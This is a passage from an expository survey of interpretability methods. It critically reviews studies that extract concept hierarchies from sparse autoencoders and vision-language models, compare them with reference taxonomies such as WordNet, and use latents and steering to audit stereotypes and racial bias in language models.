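The sums run over pairs of images x and y, a(x) is the latent's value on x, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sim(x, y) is the cosine between the two images' representations. A latent for tennis rackets should score higher than one for sport, because pictures of rackets look more alike. The other measures are:

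| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| The parent is more general than the child | share of links in which s is lower for the parent |
| Siblings belong together | average similarity between the images that most activate them |
| The child implies the parent | P(parent active, given child active) |
| The parent is at least as strong as the child | P(a_parent ≥ a_child, given both active) |
| The parent usually appears in a specific form | P(at least one child active, given parent active) |
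| The two rise and fall together | rank correlation between the parent's value and its strongest child's, on inputs with an active child |

The measure of generality was validated on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose categories form a known hierarchy. It scored about 94% of the links between categories correctly. It can still accept a wrong link, because it counts any narrow group of similar pictures as more specific than a varied group, even when the first is not a kind of the second.

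Grandien and colleagues trained six types of autoencoder: an ordinary one, the two Matryoshka versions, matching pursuit, H-SAE, and EWG-SAE, which divides its latents into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. Each had about 6,144 latents. The activations came from three models that process images. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, Meta's DINOv2 learned from pictures alone, and Google's Gemma-4 E2B is a language model that also accepts images. H-SAE defines its own graph, and for the other five types the researchers built one from coverage.

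For CLIP, the average graphs over three training runs were as follows. Depth 1 means the most general concepts, so a concept at depth 3 has at least two levels above it:

| | Latents in the graph | Links | Latents at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
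| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the graphs are essentially two levels deep. Only nested sparsity produced many deeper concepts (1,147 for CLIP, 315 for DINOv2 and 588 for Gemma-4). The number for CLIP probably overstates how much hierarchy there is. Concepts were clearly more specific at the second level than at the first, but the levels below that differed little. About 1,700 latents, mostly at the lower levels, also overlapped with a sibling on more than half of the images that activated either one, so some of the apparent depth may come from near-duplicates.

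The ordinary autoencoder did better than its design would suggest. About a third of its latents formed a graph, in which parents were usually more general than their children and siblings were usually related. Its main weakness was that children were rarely active when their parents were. Nested dictionaries, which had reduced absorption in language models, mostly produced general concepts here, and parents were hardly more general than their children.

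H-SAE guaranteed that no child was active without its parent, but its generality score was close to zero, whereas random latents would score 0.5. The parent was therefore nearly always more specific than its child. Most children responded to images with nothing obvious in common, even when the parent had a clear subject such as kitchens and living rooms.

This contradicts the encouraging examples from the H-SAE paper, but the versions trained on Gemma 2 had thousands of parents. Grandien and colleagues' version had 361, with 16 children each, to keep the total comparable with the other designs. The small number of parents or the use of visual data could explain some of the failure. Either way, a designer who fixes the links in advance cannot assume that the linked concepts will be meaningful.

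### Soft absorption

In absorption as Chanin and colleagues defined it, the parent stops activating. Grandien and colleagues also found a gradual form they call soft absorption, where the parent stays active but its value falls as the child's rises.

A variation on the canine example produces this pattern. Let the activation on a dog be c + td, where t is larger the more clearly the picture shows a dog. Suppose the dog latent has taken over half of the canine direction, so that its own direction is proportional to 0.5c + d. To reconstruct the activation exactly, the two latents need these values:

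| How clearly the picture shows a dog (t) | Value of "canine" (1 − 0.5t) | Value of "dog" (1.12t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.68 |

Both latents are active in every row, so the graph builder finds perfect coverage. But the pictures with the clearest dogs have the weakest reading for "canine". An auditor who discarded low values as noise would lose those pictures first.

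In the experiments, the average correlation between parents and children was above zero for every type of autoencoder. But every type, including H-SAE and both Matryoshka versions, also had a substantial number of parents with negative correlations.

The sparsity penalty only partly explains this pattern. Most of the designs that Grandien and colleagues tested limit how many latents are active but do not penalise how strongly they activate, so weakening a parent without silencing it does not directly increase sparsity. This weakening may be an intermediate stage before complete absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent activations could be more useful than a very sparse one without a meaningful structure.

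A parent concept can reasonably have a lower value than its child. In one graph, "egg" falls under "chicken", but a picture may clearly show an egg without showing which bird laid it. The two measures of strength are therefore informative as averages over many pictures, not as rules for each one.

### Angels, eggs and billiard tables

In the CLIP graph with nested sparsity, the group for birds includes angels. Grandien and colleagues suggest that this is because of the angels' wings and feathers. If this is an error, it could have arisen in several places.

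CLIP may represent angels as partly bird-like. Pictures of angels resemble pictures of birds, so a model trained on pictures would probably learn the resemblance even if its training data contained nothing false. To check this, one could train a probe for "bird" on photographs without angels and see whether it classifies angels as birds. If it doesn't, the autoencoder has mixed two things that the model keeps apart, as happened with the letters in Gemma 2 2B. Alternatively, the latent may stand for winged creatures, and the label "birds" is wrong.

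The group called "pool", which contains swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, is easier to explain. CLIP learned from captions, and English uses the same word for the swimming pool and the game, which may be why CLIP places them close together despite their different appearance. If so, the captions were accurate and the extractor has correctly reported a real property of the model, but it would be a mistake to read a shared name as an "is a kind of" relationship. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so this explanation could be tested by checking whether its representations keep swimming pools and billiard tables apart. Grandien and colleagues do not report this comparison.

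The graph builder puts eggs under "chicken" because it links things that appear together and cannot distinguish a kind from a part or a product. Some other groups are plainly the extractor's failures. In one, a latent for birds against an open sky was automatically labeled "asheville", the name of a city in North Carolina, and its children included plants and pictures of the moon.

These cases need different remedies. Retraining the model on other captions might separate the two kinds of pool, but it would not fix a bad label. The graph looks the same in every case, so an auditor would have to check the model's activations and behaviour before attributing a strange link to the model.

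### How far the results depend on the extractor

The choice of graph builder affects the results for all the designs except H-SAE. When Grandien and colleagues varied the coverage threshold, the size of the graphs and some scores changed, but the ranking of the designs stayed largely the same. Replacing coverage with a cosine-based measure also preserved the main trends. The cosine-based measure even yielded a graph of about 500 latents for matching pursuit, though the parent was more general than the child in only 3% of that graph's links.

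With a threshold of 0.9, complete absorption also goes unmeasured, because it leaves no link in the graph to score. Grandien and colleagues' measures therefore describe the quality of the links a method finds, but give little indication of how many it misses. For an auditor, a missing link between a group and a harmful property could matter more than a false one.

The comparison covers only visual data, even for Gemma-4, where the autoencoders take as input the model's activations for image patches. It also omits Tree SAE, Jin and colleagues' penalty and the adaptive graph SAE, so the only evidence on the newest designs comes from teams with their own designs to promote.

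Repeated training runs gave graphs of similar size and depth. For nested sparsity on CLIP, the number of deeper concepts varied by about 29 around an average of 1,147. But graphs of similar size and depth can link different concepts, and Grandien and colleagues do not report how many links recurred across runs. An auditor who found a suspicious link would need to retrain the autoencoder several times and check whether the link reappeared.

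## Can an extracted hierarchy be checked against a reference taxonomy?

An auditor who finds a strange link in an extracted hierarchy, such as angels under birds, has to decide whether the link is wrong. One option is to compare the whole hierarchy with a human-compiled taxonomy and correct the model where the two differ. Researchers have tried this on vision-language models such as CLIP, which represent pictures and captions as vectors in the same space. The procedure is limited as an audit because some of its scores are too high for trees that group everything wrongly, and the reference taxonomy can also contain errors.

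### From ten classes to a tree

Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, proposed an early version. The auditor first chooses the lowest classes. Their tests used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The method then has three steps:

1. Give each class a vector by passing a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" through the model.
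2. Join the two closest vectors into a group, and repeat until one group contains everything. This is agglomerative clustering, and each group's vector is the average of its members' vectors.
3. Name each group after the nearest concept in a list of candidates.

The candidate parents come from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, and include anything connected to a member of the group by relations such as "is a", "part of" or "has property". The parent of "cat" and "dog" could be "mammal" or "indoors". Keser and colleagues chose this broad list to capture groupings people might not expect. In their illustration, a model sorts frogs, cats, dogs and horses by their usual photo background instead of by biology. Such a tree would be a useful warning, but its links would not mean "is a kind of".

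To test whether a tree describes the model, they classified pictures by starting at the top of the tree and moving at each branch to the child whose vector was closest to the picture's. The usual method compares the picture directly with all ten class vectors. For the largest CLIP model they tested, the tree method was right 92% of the time and the usual method 95%. For a smaller model, with only the class names as prompts, the tree method was right 46% of the time and the usual method 70%. The smaller model's tree first separated out vehicles and then a group named "meat".

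They compared the models with a reference taxonomy by adding each class's parents from the reference to the prompt, so that "cat" became something like "animal, pet, cat". The largest model's accuracy fell from 95% to 52% with parents from WordNet and to 54% with parents from GPT-4. They took this as a sign that the model's knowledge conflicts with these hierarchies or does not cover parts of them. But the model mostly misclassified classes whose added parents included technical terms such as "non-mammalian vertebrate", which probably rarely appear in captions. An unfamiliar phrase could shift the vector for "frog" even if the model groups frogs correctly. Adding unrelated phrases of the same length would show how much of the drop is due to wording.

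Keser and colleagues also report that using parents from the model's own tree hardly changed accuracy. But the three figures they give for this are identical to those for walking down the tree, so it is unclear whether they come from a separate test.

### Thirteen models

*Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, March 2026) extended the method to 13 models from the CLIP, ALIGN, FLAVA and SigLIP families. It used four sets of classes and took the class vectors from photographs, text or both, which gave 156 combinations.

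The method took its group names from WordNet and could use each name only once, so every group received a name, even if no good one existed. In one tree based on photographs, the parent of "bird" and "deer" was "avifaunal", a word for bird life.

Walking down the tree worked much less well when there were more classes:

| | Number of classes | Usual accuracy (%) | Accuracy of the walk (%) | Share of usual accuracy kept (%) |
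|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87 | 82 | 94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63 | 35 | 55 |
| CUB (bird species) | 200 | 49 | 22 | 37 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 68 | 18 | 26 |

The ImageNet trees were also very lopsided, with an average depth of 51 levels, while an evenly branching binary tree needs only ten for 1,000 classes. An auditor who took such a tree to show how the model classifies pictures would usually be wrong.

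Schwalbe and colleagues also let the walk stop at a general category when no child was close enough. On the larger sets, this brought the prediction closer to the last correct branch of the extracted tree, but not to the right concept in an independent taxonomy.

A high score on this test would not show that the model uses the hierarchy. The usual method compares a picture directly with the classes, so the parents in the hierarchy do not affect the model's ordinary answer.

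### Scoring a wrong tree

Schwalbe and colleagues compared their trees with SUMO, OpenCyc and YAGO, three ontologies (formal catalogues of concepts and the relations between them). Their main measure is the consistency score. To illustrate it, suppose the reference divides "animal" into "canine" and "fish", while the extracted tree groups the dog with the goldfish as pets and the wolf with the shark as predators.

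The measure first matches each group to the most specific reference concept that covers all its members. For the dog and the goldfish, this is "animal". It then counts the steps δ down the reference from the parent's concept to the child's, and scores the link as

min(1, 1/(0.5δ))

or 0 if there is no path. One or two steps earn full marks, three earn 0.67 and four earn 0.5. The tree's score is the average over its links:

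| Links in the extracted tree | Matching reference concepts | Steps | Score of each link |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the whole tree to each of the two pairs | animal to animal | 0 | undefined |
| from each pair to its two members | animal to dog, goldfish, wolf or shark | 2 | 1 |

The formula divides by zero for the first two links. If they count as full agreement, which seems natural when the concepts coincide, the wrong tree scores 1. If they count as failures, the tree scores 4/6, or 0.67.

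The same leniency applies with any tree-shaped reference. A group contains all the members of the groups below it, so the reference concept that covers it is either the same as the concept covering any group below it or higher up. A path therefore always exists, and only long jumps can lower the score. The paper gives a score of 0 for a link from "canine" to "equine", but that would require matching groups by the names the method gave them, which the published formula does not do.

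Schwalbe and colleagues also used an edit distance. This is the smallest number of deletions, insertions and renamings that turn one tree into another, divided by the number needed to delete the first tree and build the second from scratch. Renaming two animals repairs the wrong tree. Each tree has seven nodes, so the distance is 2/14, or 0.14, which suggests a close match even though both pairs are wrong.

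Raw scores like these mean little without a baseline. Schwalbe and colleagues report that the edit distance between two random trees is about 0.54 for trees with 1,000 leaves and about 0.35 for very small trees. They give no baseline for the consistency score, but the results on birds suggest that it would be high. When the class vectors came from text, the models identified only 4.4% of the birds correctly, yet their trees scored 0.98 against both SUMO and OpenCyc. These ontologies may have so few levels between "bird" and individual species that almost any grouping is consistent with them.

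### Clustering always returns a tree

Suppose a model arranges the four animals in a square around the origin, as in the earlier example of half-spaces, with one axis separating canines from fish and the other separating pets from predators. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the dog and either the wolf or the goldfish is 1, and between the dog and the shark it is 2.

Clustering has to join the dog to either the wolf or the goldfish first, and the order of the input list may decide which. One choice produces a tree that matches the reference and the other produces a tree with both pairs wrong, even though the model is the same and represents both groupings equally well.

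The algorithm would return one of about 34 million possible binary trees even for ten random vectors, so getting a tree is no evidence that the model has one. Each group has exactly two branches and one parent, so the tree also can't show that a dog is both a canine and a pet.

Running the same procedure on an untrained network is one way to expose this. Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues did so with ordinary image classifiers in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction* (2023). They built a graph of which neurons tended to be active together, turned its nodes into vectors and clustered the vectors for the output classes. They then named the groups with WordNet categories and compared the links with WordNet's.

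Their measure was an F-score, twice the number of shared links divided by the total number of links in the two taxonomies. They calculated it for direct links alone and again with indirect links included, so that placing "German shepherd" under "dog" counts even though WordNet has "shepherd dog" in between. With one of their two ways of making the vectors, the best scores were:

| | CIFAR-100, direct | CIFAR-100, with indirect | ImageNet, direct | ImageNet, with indirect |
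|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained VGG-16 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Trained VGG-16 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| ResNet | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| ResNet trained with the hierarchy | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Training clearly makes a difference, but on direct links the untrained network reached half or more of the trained VGG-16's score. The naming step probably explains much of this, because it uses the reference. It gives a group C the category t that makes

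2 × (members of C that belong to t) / (members of C + members of t)

as large as possible overall. In the tree of pets and predators, each pair contains one canine and one fish, so both names fit both pairs with a score of 0.5. Calling one pair "canine" and the other "fish" makes four of the six links correct, for an F-score of 0.67. Horta and colleagues would have had no way of knowing this without the untrained network.

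An untrained network shows what the procedure yields without learning, but a trained model could score higher without having nested categories. Another check is to compare distances in the tree with the original distances. In the example, if clustering joins the canines first, the tree places the dog 1.5 from the goldfish, which is the average distance between the two pairs. The actual distance is 1, the same as between the dog and the wolf. Discrepancies across many classes that are large compared with those for vectors with a known hierarchy would indicate that the clustering imposed a hierarchy the original vectors don't have.

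Schwalbe and colleagues found that their trees were fairly stable when the photographs changed, with at most a few close neighbours swapping positions. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the model has a hierarchy. A model without one can also have stable distances between its classes, and clustering would then return the same tree each time.

### Photographs and text give different trees

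The 2026 study's main finding is that image encoders classify better, while text encoders produce more plausible hierarchies. Class vectors from photographs gave an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 52% for vectors from text. The text-based trees scored higher on consistency, but only by 0.015 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.032.

The first difference comes mostly from birds. Without them, the averages are about 74% and 67%. The consistency comparison excludes birds, so the two parts of the finding are based on different sets of classes. On birds, the photograph-based trees were more consistent with YAGO, at 0.87 compared with 0.82.

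The prompts for the text vectors may also have contained part of the reference hierarchies. They included WordNet definitions, which usually name a broader category, such as "amphibian" for a frog, and existing mappings link WordNet to the three reference ontologies. Repeating the comparison with class names alone would show whether the definitions affected the result.

It is clearer that the two encoders organise the same classes differently. Each model's photograph-based and text-based trees had an average edit distance of between 0.56 and 0.65, at least as large as the distance between random trees. An auditor who checked only the text encoder would learn little about how the model groups pictures.

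Schwalbe and colleagues also describe a trade-off between accuracy and plausibility, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.46 depending on the ontology. But these correlations pool all four sets of classes, so differences between the sets could produce them. Accuracy was lowest on birds and highest on CIFAR-10, while consistency was generally the other way round. Across models, the trade-off is absent or reversed. The SigLIP model that takes higher-resolution images had both the highest accuracy and the highest consistency with SUMO and YAGO.

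### Moving a model towards the reference

To correct a hierarchy, Schwalbe and colleagues calculated how far apart each pair of pictures should be:

target distance = 2 × (current distance between the pictures) + (distance between their classes in the reference, rescaled) − 2 × (current distance between their classes)

The first term preserves differences between individual pictures, the second adds the reference taxonomy, and the third removes the old arrangement of the classes. An algorithm called UMAP moves the pictures' vectors to fit these distances, and a small network then learns to move the vectors of new pictures in a similar way. The network adjusts the original model's output without changing the model itself.

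They tested this on CIFAR-10 with four models, using the closest matching trees from SUMO as targets:

| | Distance to target after correction (before = 1) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 0.79 | 80 | 68 |
| CLIP | 0.73 | 96 | 84 |
| FLAVA | 0.71 | 92 | 78 |
| SigLIP | 0.89 | 93 | 82 |

These accuracies use class vectors from photographs. With vectors from text, accuracy fell by 17 to 22 percentage points. Schwalbe and colleagues call the loss moderate, but even with vectors from photographs, CLIP's error rate rose from about 4% to 16% on ten easy classes, and most of the distance to the reference remained.

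Another test swapped two classes, such as automobile and frog, in the model's own tree and used the result as the target. Correction reduced the distance to these absurd trees by 15% to 41%, compared with 11% to 29% for the trees from SUMO. The correction step moves a model towards whatever tree is used as the target, so any fault in the reference can pass into the corrected vectors.

### The "person" branch of ImageNet

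How serious such faults can be became clear from ImageNet, whose full version illustrates 21,841 WordNet concepts with some 14 million pictures. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, a paper presented in 2020, examined the 2,832 categories under "person". (The 1,000 classes that most experiments use include only three of them: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.)

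They first had 12 graduate students flag unsafe labels, which included slurs, profanities, and labels that could offend when misapplied, such as those for religion or sexual orientation. "Orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist" were flagged because they could offend when misapplied. The students flagged 1,593 categories, or 56%. In 2009, ImageNet's creators had removed concepts marked as offensive or derogatory in WordNet, but many other offensive concepts had no such warning.

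Crowd workers then rated, from 1 to 5, how easily each of the remaining 1,239 categories called up a mental picture. Only 158 scored 4 or higher. "Rock star" scored 4.86, "job candidate" 2.64 and "hobbyist" 1.20. ImageNet still had pictures for the low-scoring categories because search engines return distinctive examples. A search for Bahamians, for instance, may return people in traditional costume, although one often can't tell from a photograph whether someone is Bahamian.

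A classifier can easily learn such categories. Yang and colleagues trained one on 143 of the safe categories, and it identified 89% of the test pictures for "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Many of those pictures showed artefacts instead of people, so high accuracy does not show that a category is visible in the people themselves.

The ratings also have limits. Twelve students from one department can't settle what is offensive, and Yang and colleagues expected the answer to change over time. "Daughter" received the maximum imageability score of 5.0, perhaps because people with daughters find one easy to imagine, but nothing in a picture distinguishes a daughter from other women and girls.

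ImageNet's public statement, *Towards Fairer Datasets*, says the team disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, except for the 1,000 standard classes. ImageNet later reported removing 2,702 "person" categories from the full version, slightly more than the 2,674 that Yang and colleagues had counted as unsafe or hard to picture. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) notes that earlier critics had found the original categories for people highly problematic.

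### What agreement and disagreement tell an auditor

WordNet lists slurs as kinds of person, which is defensible as a record of English usage. But a model that placed the same slurs under "person" would score well for matching the reference. None of the measures described here would detect a problem, because the link is correct by WordNet's standard and the harm lies in using the category at all. Similarly, if an auditor used WordNet to name groups of classes of people without filtering the list, the method could attach a slur to a group because the slur's vector was the nearest.

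Disagreement with a reference taxonomy is also hard to interpret. A vision model that did not separate Bahamians from other people would correctly depart from ImageNet's original hierarchy. A model that groups dogs with goldfish may have learned the category of pets, which is sensible but missing from the reference. The references also differ from one another. The 13 models' average scores were 0.77 to 0.79 against YAGO, but 0.86 to 0.89 against SUMO and OpenCyc, so the choice of ontology affected the scores more than the choice of model.

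An auditor would therefore need to examine each disagreement, ideally with a reference written for the purpose. For categories of people, that reference would have to list unacceptable groupings and inferences. WordNet, which lists neither, places "Zen Buddhist" under "person", but a model could reproduce that link exactly and still attribute false properties to Zen Buddhists.

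## Would a concept hierarchy reveal harmful generalisations about groups of people?

A stereotype has the same form as an inherited property, because it is applied to people on the basis of a category, such as a religion or a nationality, when nothing else is known about them. If a map of a model's categories also showed the properties attached to each one, an auditor could look up "Zen Buddhist" and see whether "dishonest" was linked to it, without having to guess which question might reveal the association.

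A concept hierarchy would help because a model's answers to test questions can conceal its associations. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) gave image models from Google and OpenAI pairs of faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay. Both models refused more than 90% of the time. Yet they often complied with requests to make a face look gay or straight, and a classifier could tell the two sets of edited pictures apart with 83% to 88% accuracy. This shows that a model can have an association it refuses to state, though not that the models would treat gay people worse, since the requests called for a visible difference.

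### Near-implications and tendencies

The main difficulty is that hierarchies record links that almost always hold, while most stereotypes are tendencies. Suppose a latent for crime is active on 12% of the texts about one nationality and 3% of the texts about another. An auditor would want to know about this fourfold difference. But a hierarchy that draws a link only when the crime latent is active on more than 80% of a nationality's texts would link neither nationality to crime.

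Real methods are about as strict, with thresholds of 70% and 90% in the studies described earlier. Such thresholds suit "a dog is a canine", which has no exceptions, but not stereotypes, because even a prejudiced newspaper doesn't mention crime in four out of five articles about a group.

Lowering the threshold to 10% would reveal the link for the first nationality, but it would also connect that nationality to football, food, elections and anything else that appears in at least a tenth of its texts. It would still miss a difference between 9% and 2%. Comparing the nationalities directly works better because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and would show that 12% is four times 3%. The comparison needs enough data, however. With 1,000 texts per nationality, the counts would be 120 and 30, which is far too large a difference to be chance, whereas 50 texts each would give about six and one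 or two, which could easily be chance. An auditor who compared two groups on all 16,000 latents of a typical dictionary, at the usual 5% significance level, would also expect about 800 false alarms.

Differences in real models can be much smaller than this. Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, gave five models short prompts about five religions, such as "This is the Quran", and looked up the 20 most active latents for each prompt. They then collected the texts that activate these latents most strongly, and counted how many contained one of 12 words related to crime. The results for three of the models were:

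| | Islam | Hinduism | Christianity | Judaism | Buddhism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 3.46% | 2.65% | 2.44% | 2.20% | 2.12% |
| GPT-2 small | 6.88% | 7.13% | 6.43% | 6.74% | 6.72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.23% | 4.44% | 2.52% | 2.54% | 3.26% |

No threshold for a hierarchy would detect any of these. They are also only indirect evidence of what the models associate with each religion. The word list includes "shooting", which could come from a text about basketball, and a latent that is active on "This is the Quran" may be responding to "This is".

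Simbeck and Mahran also counted the latents that each religion's prompts shared with prompts about terrorism. Prompts about Islam shared the most in all five models. In Gemma 2 2B they shared 45, against 36 or 37 for the other four religions, but in Llama 3.1 8B they shared only one more than the next religion. The nearly identical counts for the other four religions suggest that most of the shared latents respond to something all the prompts have in common.

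Another option is to replace the hierarchy with links of varying thickness between concepts. In *GPT and Prejudice* (2025), Mahran and Simbeck trained a small language model on 37 novels by women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and used sparse autoencoders to map 11 concepts, such as "female", "marriage" and "wealth". The more latents two concepts shared, the thicker the link between them. "Female" was linked to nearly every major concept, while "male" had fewer links and more latents of its own. In the last layer, marriage was strongly linked to society and wealth but only weakly to love, which fits the plots of many of these novels.

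A map like this could show the 12% as a thick line and the 3% as a thin one, but a line's thickness depends on the prompts as well as the model. Mahran and Simbeck labelled each of their 665 prompts with every concept it evoked, so "His wife" counted as female, male and marriage. A latent for wives would link "female" to "marriage" simply because of what the word means. An auditor would have to separate links like this from those that reflect a generalisation about women.

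### Separating news topics from stereotypes

The 12% could have an innocent explanation. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that the auditor's texts include more news reports about the first nationality than about the second:

| | First nationality | Second nationality |
|---|---|---|
| News reports on which the crime latent is active | 120 of 300 (40%) | 30 of 75 (40%) |
| Other texts on which it is active | 0 of 700 | 0 of 925 |
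| All texts | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

Within each kind of text, the latent responds the same way to both nationalities. The fourfold difference comes entirely from how often each nationality appears in each kind of text, and the latent may simply be detecting reports of crimes.

Matched texts remove this explanation. The auditor takes a set of texts, writes each one twice with only the nationality changed, and calculates

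average of [z(text with first nationality) − z(text with second nationality)]

where z is the value of the crime latent. If the mix of topics were the whole explanation, the result would be close to zero. If the latent becomes more active when "a man waited outside the bank" acquires the first nationality, the model has added something that the text doesn't contain. News coverage may still be the original cause, but the association is now in the model.

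Matched texts don't show whether the association affects any decision. To test that, the auditor has to intervene, for instance by ablating the crime latent while the model decides whether a landlord should accept an applicant of the first nationality. If the decision changes, but the same ablation makes no difference for the second nationality, the model was using the association. If nothing changes, the model may not use the association in this task, or it may also represent it elsewhere.

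*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) describes a real case that includes both kinds of test. The study used hospital discharge notes to find the latents in two Gemma 2 models that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the notes mention race. The best latent in each model responded to words such as "African American". On clinical notes, the latents also responded to medical conditions more common among Black patients, and to incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine use.

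That pattern alone could reflect which patients the hospital treated. So Ahsan and Wallace steered the models with the latent and asked whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and by 80 in the 9B model. Steering with a latent for white patients lowered it by 1 point in the 2B model and raised it by 9 in the 9B model. The models also had to explain their answers. After steering towards "Black", none of the explanations mentioned race, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the cause.

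A patient's race probably has a smaller effect in ordinary use than in these results. Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced. The latent also responds to incarceration, so adding its direction may have made the model treat the patient as someone who was Black and had been in prison, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Their matched notes give a better idea of the size of the effect. They inserted "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical notes and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of a particular condition. In the 2B model, "African-American" raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.15 for cocaine abuse, which multiplies the odds by about 1.16. In the 9B model, it raised them by 0.51 for uterine fibroids, a factor of about 1.67. When asked whether to give pain medication, the 2B model favoured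 Black patients and the 9B model favoured white ones. These differences are statistically significant, but much less dramatic than the steering results.

### When the outputs look fair

Sometimes a matched test finds almost no difference in behaviour. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested mortgage decisions by Google's Gemma 3 12B in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft from May. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and White Americans in the other. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, split almost evenly between those favouring the Black name and those favouring the White name.

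The activations did differ. At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the average activations for White names from those for Black names, and then used the resulting vector μ to steer the model:

h_new = h ± αμ

They applied this to 100 pairs of applications. Adding μ at layers 18 to 24 with the highest strength, α = 40, turned almost all of the model's 32 approvals of applications with White names into denials. Steering had much less effect with the other combinations of name, decision and direction. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, which also approved both groups at similar rates, steering mostly changed decisions about applicants with Black names. So an auditor who knows which group steering affects more in one model can infer little about another.

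The steering result shows that Gemma could use this direction to deny mortgages, but the model doesn't seem to do so when it reads a normal application. Steering with α = 40 moves the activations by about 40% of their usual size, whereas changing the name moves them by μ on average, which is about 1%. In the matched applications, a change of that ordinary size had almost no effect on the decisions.

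As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group. The vectors from these pairs changed far fewer decisions, but they were also much shorter, so the same value of α changed the activations less. A random vector as long as μ would have been a stricter control. They also report that the length of μ grows from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, which they interpret as the model amplifying race. But μ is about 1% of the overall size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so much of the growth in the later layers comes from all activations becoming larger.

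The evidence that I would call most worrying for an auditor comes from a different experiment. 

They had another language model write new instructions for the mortgage task, and kept those that widened the gap between the two groups without mentioning race. On 500 new pairs of applications, the best instructions from four separate runs gave these approval rates:

| What the instructions emphasised | White names | Black names |
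|---|---|---|
| Name and region as signs of credibility | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| Whether name and location fit together | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| Career and place of residence | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Whether the applicant seems familiar | 19.6% | 17.8% |

The gap is largest when the instructions tell the model to consider the name. Gemma therefore has an association between names and creditworthiness that normally doesn't affect its decisions, but a lender could activate it with neutral-sounding wording. This risk is more realistic than a push of 40% because it requires no steering.

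A map built from latents would not have shown the association. Tripathy and Buckmann applied sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 latents to four layers of Gemma and looked for the latents whose activity differed most between Black and White names, after allowing for income, credit score and the other details. None of the top latents was recognisably connected with race. They suggest that the information may be spread over many latents, or that the dictionary may be too small to have a latent for it.

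A larger dictionary might not solve the problem, because it would have room for latents for individual names, and each of these could absorb part of what the names have in common, as the latent for "short" absorbed "starts with S". The result doesn't contradict Ahsan and Wallace, because their latents responded to explicit mentions of race, while the mortgage applications contained only names. In both studies the researchers started with labelled groups, and Tripathy and Buckmann could obtain the vector μ only because they knew which names to compare.

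### Finding the group without the stereotype

Even when latents for a group are easy to find, they may not include the harmful link. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (September 2026), Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues studied stereotypes in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. The stereotypes concerned age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation.

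In one of their test questions, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the model has to identify who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't contain the answer, but Llama answered "grandfather" in every language except Turkish. To find latents behind such answers, the researchers compared activations on the stereotypical answer ("grandfather") with those on the alternative ("grandson"). For each category, layer and part of the layer, they kept the three latents whose activations differed most.

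Short descriptions were available for 139 of the latents selected in Llama, and 123 of these matched the right category. For age, they included latents for seniority and childhood. But "grandfather" and "grandson" differ in age, so the comparison would select a latent for old people even if the model did not associate old people with anything about phones. The comparison is useful for finding latents for groups, but an auditor is looking for the link between a group and a property.

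To see what the latents do, Tumurchuluun and colleagues ablated them one at a time and measured the change on a separate benchmark of stereotypes, in every language but Turkish. They used four collections of autoencoders:

| | Latents ablated | Active per token | Average change in bias | Significant reductions | Similar effect across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 535 | 50 | −0.055 | 9.6% | 18% |
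| Gemma, English | 744 | about 158 | −0.016 | 3.1% | 6% |
| Qwen, multilingual | 702 | about 26,900 | −0.0008 | 4.3% | 6% |
| Llama, multilingual | 499 | about 10,800 | +0.0002 | 1.8% | 7% |

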